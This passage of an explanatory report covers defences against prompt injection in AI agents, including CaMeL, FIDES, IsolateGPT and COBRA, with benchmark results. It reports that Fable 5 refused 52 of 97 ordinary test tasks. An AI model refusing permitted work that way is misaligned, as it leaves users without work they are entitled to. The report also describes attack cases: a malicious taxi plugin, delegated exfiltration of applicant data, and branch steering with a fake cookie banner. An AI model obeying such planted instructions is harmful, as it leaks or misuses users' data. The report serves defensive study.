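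Suppose Dana makes the request about Bob's document, which is a budget. Dana, Bob and Priya can all read the meeting notes, but only Dana and Bob can read the budget. The program might run like this:

| Step | Result | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | The notes | Notes file | Dana, Bob, Priya |
| Have the quarantined model find the document's name | "Budget" | Notes file | Dana, Bob, Priya |
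| Have the quarantined model find Bob's address | An email address | Notes file | Dana, Bob, Priya |
| Fetch the document with that name | The budget | Company drive, notes file | Dana, Bob |
| Send the document to that address | The interpreter checks the policy first | | |

The budget has two sources because the notes supplied its name. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule for combining readers: only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. Here that is

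{Dana, Bob, Priya} ∩ {Dana, Bob} = {Dana, Bob}.

A sensible policy for sending email requires every recipient to be one of the document's readers. Bob is a reader, so the interpreter sends the email without asking Dana. The check works even if nobody recognises a prompt injection. If planted text had replaced Bob's address with a thief's, the interpreter would refuse the call or ask Dana, since the thief is not a reader.

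A stricter policy could require approval for any address that comes from an untrusted source. CaMeL would then require Dana's approval for Bob's real address too, because other people can edit the notes.

CaMeL can also improve privacy. The privileged model never receives the notes, so neither does its provider. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model running on Dana's own computer could do it.

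FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft researchers, plans one step at a time. Tool results normally stay hidden from the planning model, but the model can open one. FIDES then treats the model's whole context as untrusted and restricts its later actions. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL when the next step depends on what a document contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility".

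### Running each plugin separately

CaMeL assumes that the tools and their descriptions can be trusted. The privileged model reads those descriptions when it writes the program, so CaMeL does not address tool poisoning.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that any plugin may be malicious. The system gives each plugin its own model and memory. A central hub chooses the plugins for each request, and all messages between plugins must go through it in a fixed format. The parts that pass these messages contain no language model, so they aren't vulnerable to prompt injection. The user must permit each exchange, either at the time or in advance.

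In one demonstration, a user asked for the cheaper of two taxi services. One service's plugin, Quick Ride, contained malicious instructions to add $10 to every fare from its competitor, Metro Hail. The attack worked when both plugins shared a model. In IsolateGPT, Quick Ride's instructions reached only Quick Ride's own model, and a separate model without any plugin compared the fares.

The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With it, 7.6% got as far as asking the user for permission, and every one of those requests carried a warning because it did not fit the hub's plan. Stopping these attacks then depends on the user refusing permission. The warnings appear only when a request looks wrong, so this reliance on the user is less worrying than it would be if they were common,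 since people tire of approvals.

IsolateGPT completed the test tasks as accurately as the other version. It was slower, but by less than 30% for about three-quarters of the requests. The slowdown is small partly because IsolateGPT does not try to solve one large problem, prompt injections that misuse the plugin that reads them. A malicious email could still manipulate an email plugin that both reads and sends mail, although the user would have to approve the outgoing message. CaMeL's data labels would help more in that case.

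### What the protection costs

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that the original version of CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Later tests of CaMeL and similar systems found much larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL to compare it with its own new system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks alongside a new agent called Randori. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the FIDES policy and its own policy inside a system called FORGE.

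| System | Tasks completed without attacks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original result | 77% | 84% with no defence |
| CaMeL, adapted for the SecureClaw test | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| CaMeL, banking tasks only | 37.5% | 67% to 71% with its policies off |
| Randori, banking tasks only | 65% to 75% | 37.5% with CaMeL |
| FIDES policy, run in FORGE | 33% | 84% with AgentDojo's own defence |
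| FORGE's policy | 62.5% | 84% with AgentDojo's own defence |
| Progent | 76% | 79% with no defence |

None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL in the SecureClaw test, and two of 1,296 succeeded against Randori. Progent, which enforces developers' rules on each tool call, cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

The results for usefulness are harder to interpret. The models and policies varied, and researchers who adapt a competitor's system may not achieve its best performance. The banking test has only 16 tasks, each run three times. Still, CaMeL completed nearly twice as many tasks with its policies off as with them on, and turning them off leaves the fixed program and the two models in place. This suggests that much of the loss in usefulness comes from the policies.

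The FIDES policy did poorly in FORGE because it forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the context. An assistant that has opened a single email may therefore be unable to do anything important for the rest of the task. FORGE's own policy allows more actions because it depends on where the data came from.

Fixed plans also fail because the model has to choose its actions before it reads the data they depend on. A user may ask for a meeting with a colleague whose calendar contains only a note about whom to contact instead. An ordinary agent reads the note and contacts that person, while CaMeL can do so only if its program already covers that case.

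More capable models write better programs and lose less performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using a version of AgentDojo in which one agent delegates work to several others.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% |
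| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 2.1% |

CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Fable 5's task figures exclude the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused even without an attack, perhaps because it misidentified the whole test as an attack.

CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's usefulness by 13 percentage points without measurably improving its security, because none of the attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. But the test used only fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 has done much worse against attackers who adapt. The argument for using CaMeL with such a model therefore depends on adaptive attacks.

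Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completed tasks is unfair to these designs in another way. A real agent without data labels asks a person to approve its risky actions, whereas benchmarks let it take them without approval, so they counted the approvals each system would need. Their system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can plan around them. At best, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES, and it completed up to 9% more tasks with no approvals. People caught few dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, so having fewer approvals to read is a security benefit.

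### Newer versions

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in the test by Peters-Gill and colleagues all exploited the delegation. In one demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, a second writes the summary, and a third sends it. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treat the planted instruction as untrusted, but the third receives the summary as part of its own instructions and sends the email.

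The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the data's labels attached. No attack in the test succeeded against it. Switching from ordinary CaMeL to multi-CaMeL reduced the share of tasks GPT-5.5 completed from 73% to 66%, but did not reduce Fable 5's.

CaMeL checks its policies one call at a time, so a long task may run for an hour before the interpreter blocks the last step. CaMeLoT instead translates the whole program into a map of the paths it could take and checks every path before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues use the example of a security team with a rule that nobody may disconnect an important computer without approval. If a path breaks that rule, CaMeLoT shows the path to the model, which can add the missing approval step.

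Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to plan for, because the plan is written before the screen's contents are known. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a program with branches for many possible events, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. This is a large loss, but it wasn't obvious beforehand that an agent could do these tasks at all if its planner never saw the screen.

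### What can still go wrong

**False information.** None of these designs ensures that untrusted text is true. In Dana's request, someone who can edit the meeting notes could replace the name of the document with that of last year's budget. If Bob is also allowed to read that budget, every check passes and he receives the wrong document.

An attacker can also use false information to influence which of a plan's actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Suppose the plan includes a step for closing cookie banners. An attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie banner, the quarantined model identifies it as a banner, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA, which gives each branch of the plan its own list of permitted destinations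 and tools. The attacker's website wouldn't be on the list for closing banners. COBRA also asks the user for critical details that no trusted source can supply.

Limiting where an agent can send data is not enough if nobody checks what it sends. Singh and Srinivasa found that when software approved requests by destination, it let through both ordinary status reports and secrets sent to the same approved address.

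CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing sensible policies and keeping them up to date. A company could have an administrator do this, but a home user probably won't. Willison, who has worked with application security for two decades, worries about users writing policies and admits he hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. Policies that are too strict also bring back approval fatigue.

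*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a program sets a value to "yes" only when an email contains a certain word, the value reveals something about the email, but CaMeL may still label it trusted. CaMeL also restarts a program after an error without carrying over all the labels, even though the error message may depend on untrusted data. Randori avoids this by testing its program on made-up data until it works, and only then running it on the real accounts. The security properties of Randori's underlying language have been proved with a proof checker, but a proof can't show that someone chose the right policy.

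**Instructions in documents.** Some tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in a document. If a colleague emails Dana a list of ten jobs and she asks the assistant to do them, the email has to determine the assistant's actions. CaMeL's planner can't read the list, so it can't plan the jobs.

Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse the email, which makes the system treat it as trusted. Dana then answers one question instead of approving ten actions. This works well if she reads the email and it contains no hidden text. If it contains invisible text, as ShadowLeak's email did, she may endorse instructions she has never read, so the platform should show her the plain text that the model will receive.

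Endorsement is safer when the data can take only a few values. If a quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of eight categories, an attacker can influence which category it picks but can't add any text. The attacker therefore has at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence. This may be harmless if the category only labels a reply, but it could matter a great deal if the category determines whether a customer gets a refund.

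### What products use

Shipped products mostly use the simpler ideas. ChatGPT restricts sinks through link protection and, for people who turn it on, Lockdown Mode. Claude Code's auto mode partly follows the two-model design, since the classifier that reviews an action doesn't read the text that tools return. This protects the classifier, but not the agent that proposes the action, which does read that text.

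Kolluri and colleagues note that Codex, GitHub Copilot and Anthropic's computer-use agent still rely on people to confirm consequential actions, and lack the data labels that would show when confirmation is unnecessary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and that they need to check whom it is acting for. CaMeL's policies are one way to automate such a check.

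The results for CaMeL, FIDES and their successors come from research prototypes. IsolateGPT's code is public, and its designers worked with LlamaIndex, a maker of software for building agents, to offer it as a ready-made package.

The stronger designs are hardest to use in general-purpose assistants, because people expect these assistants to handle almost any request and to change course when they learn something new. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that such assistants can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. A program that only sorts invoices rarely needs to change its plan, so its developer can fix the plan in advance with very little loss of usefulness.
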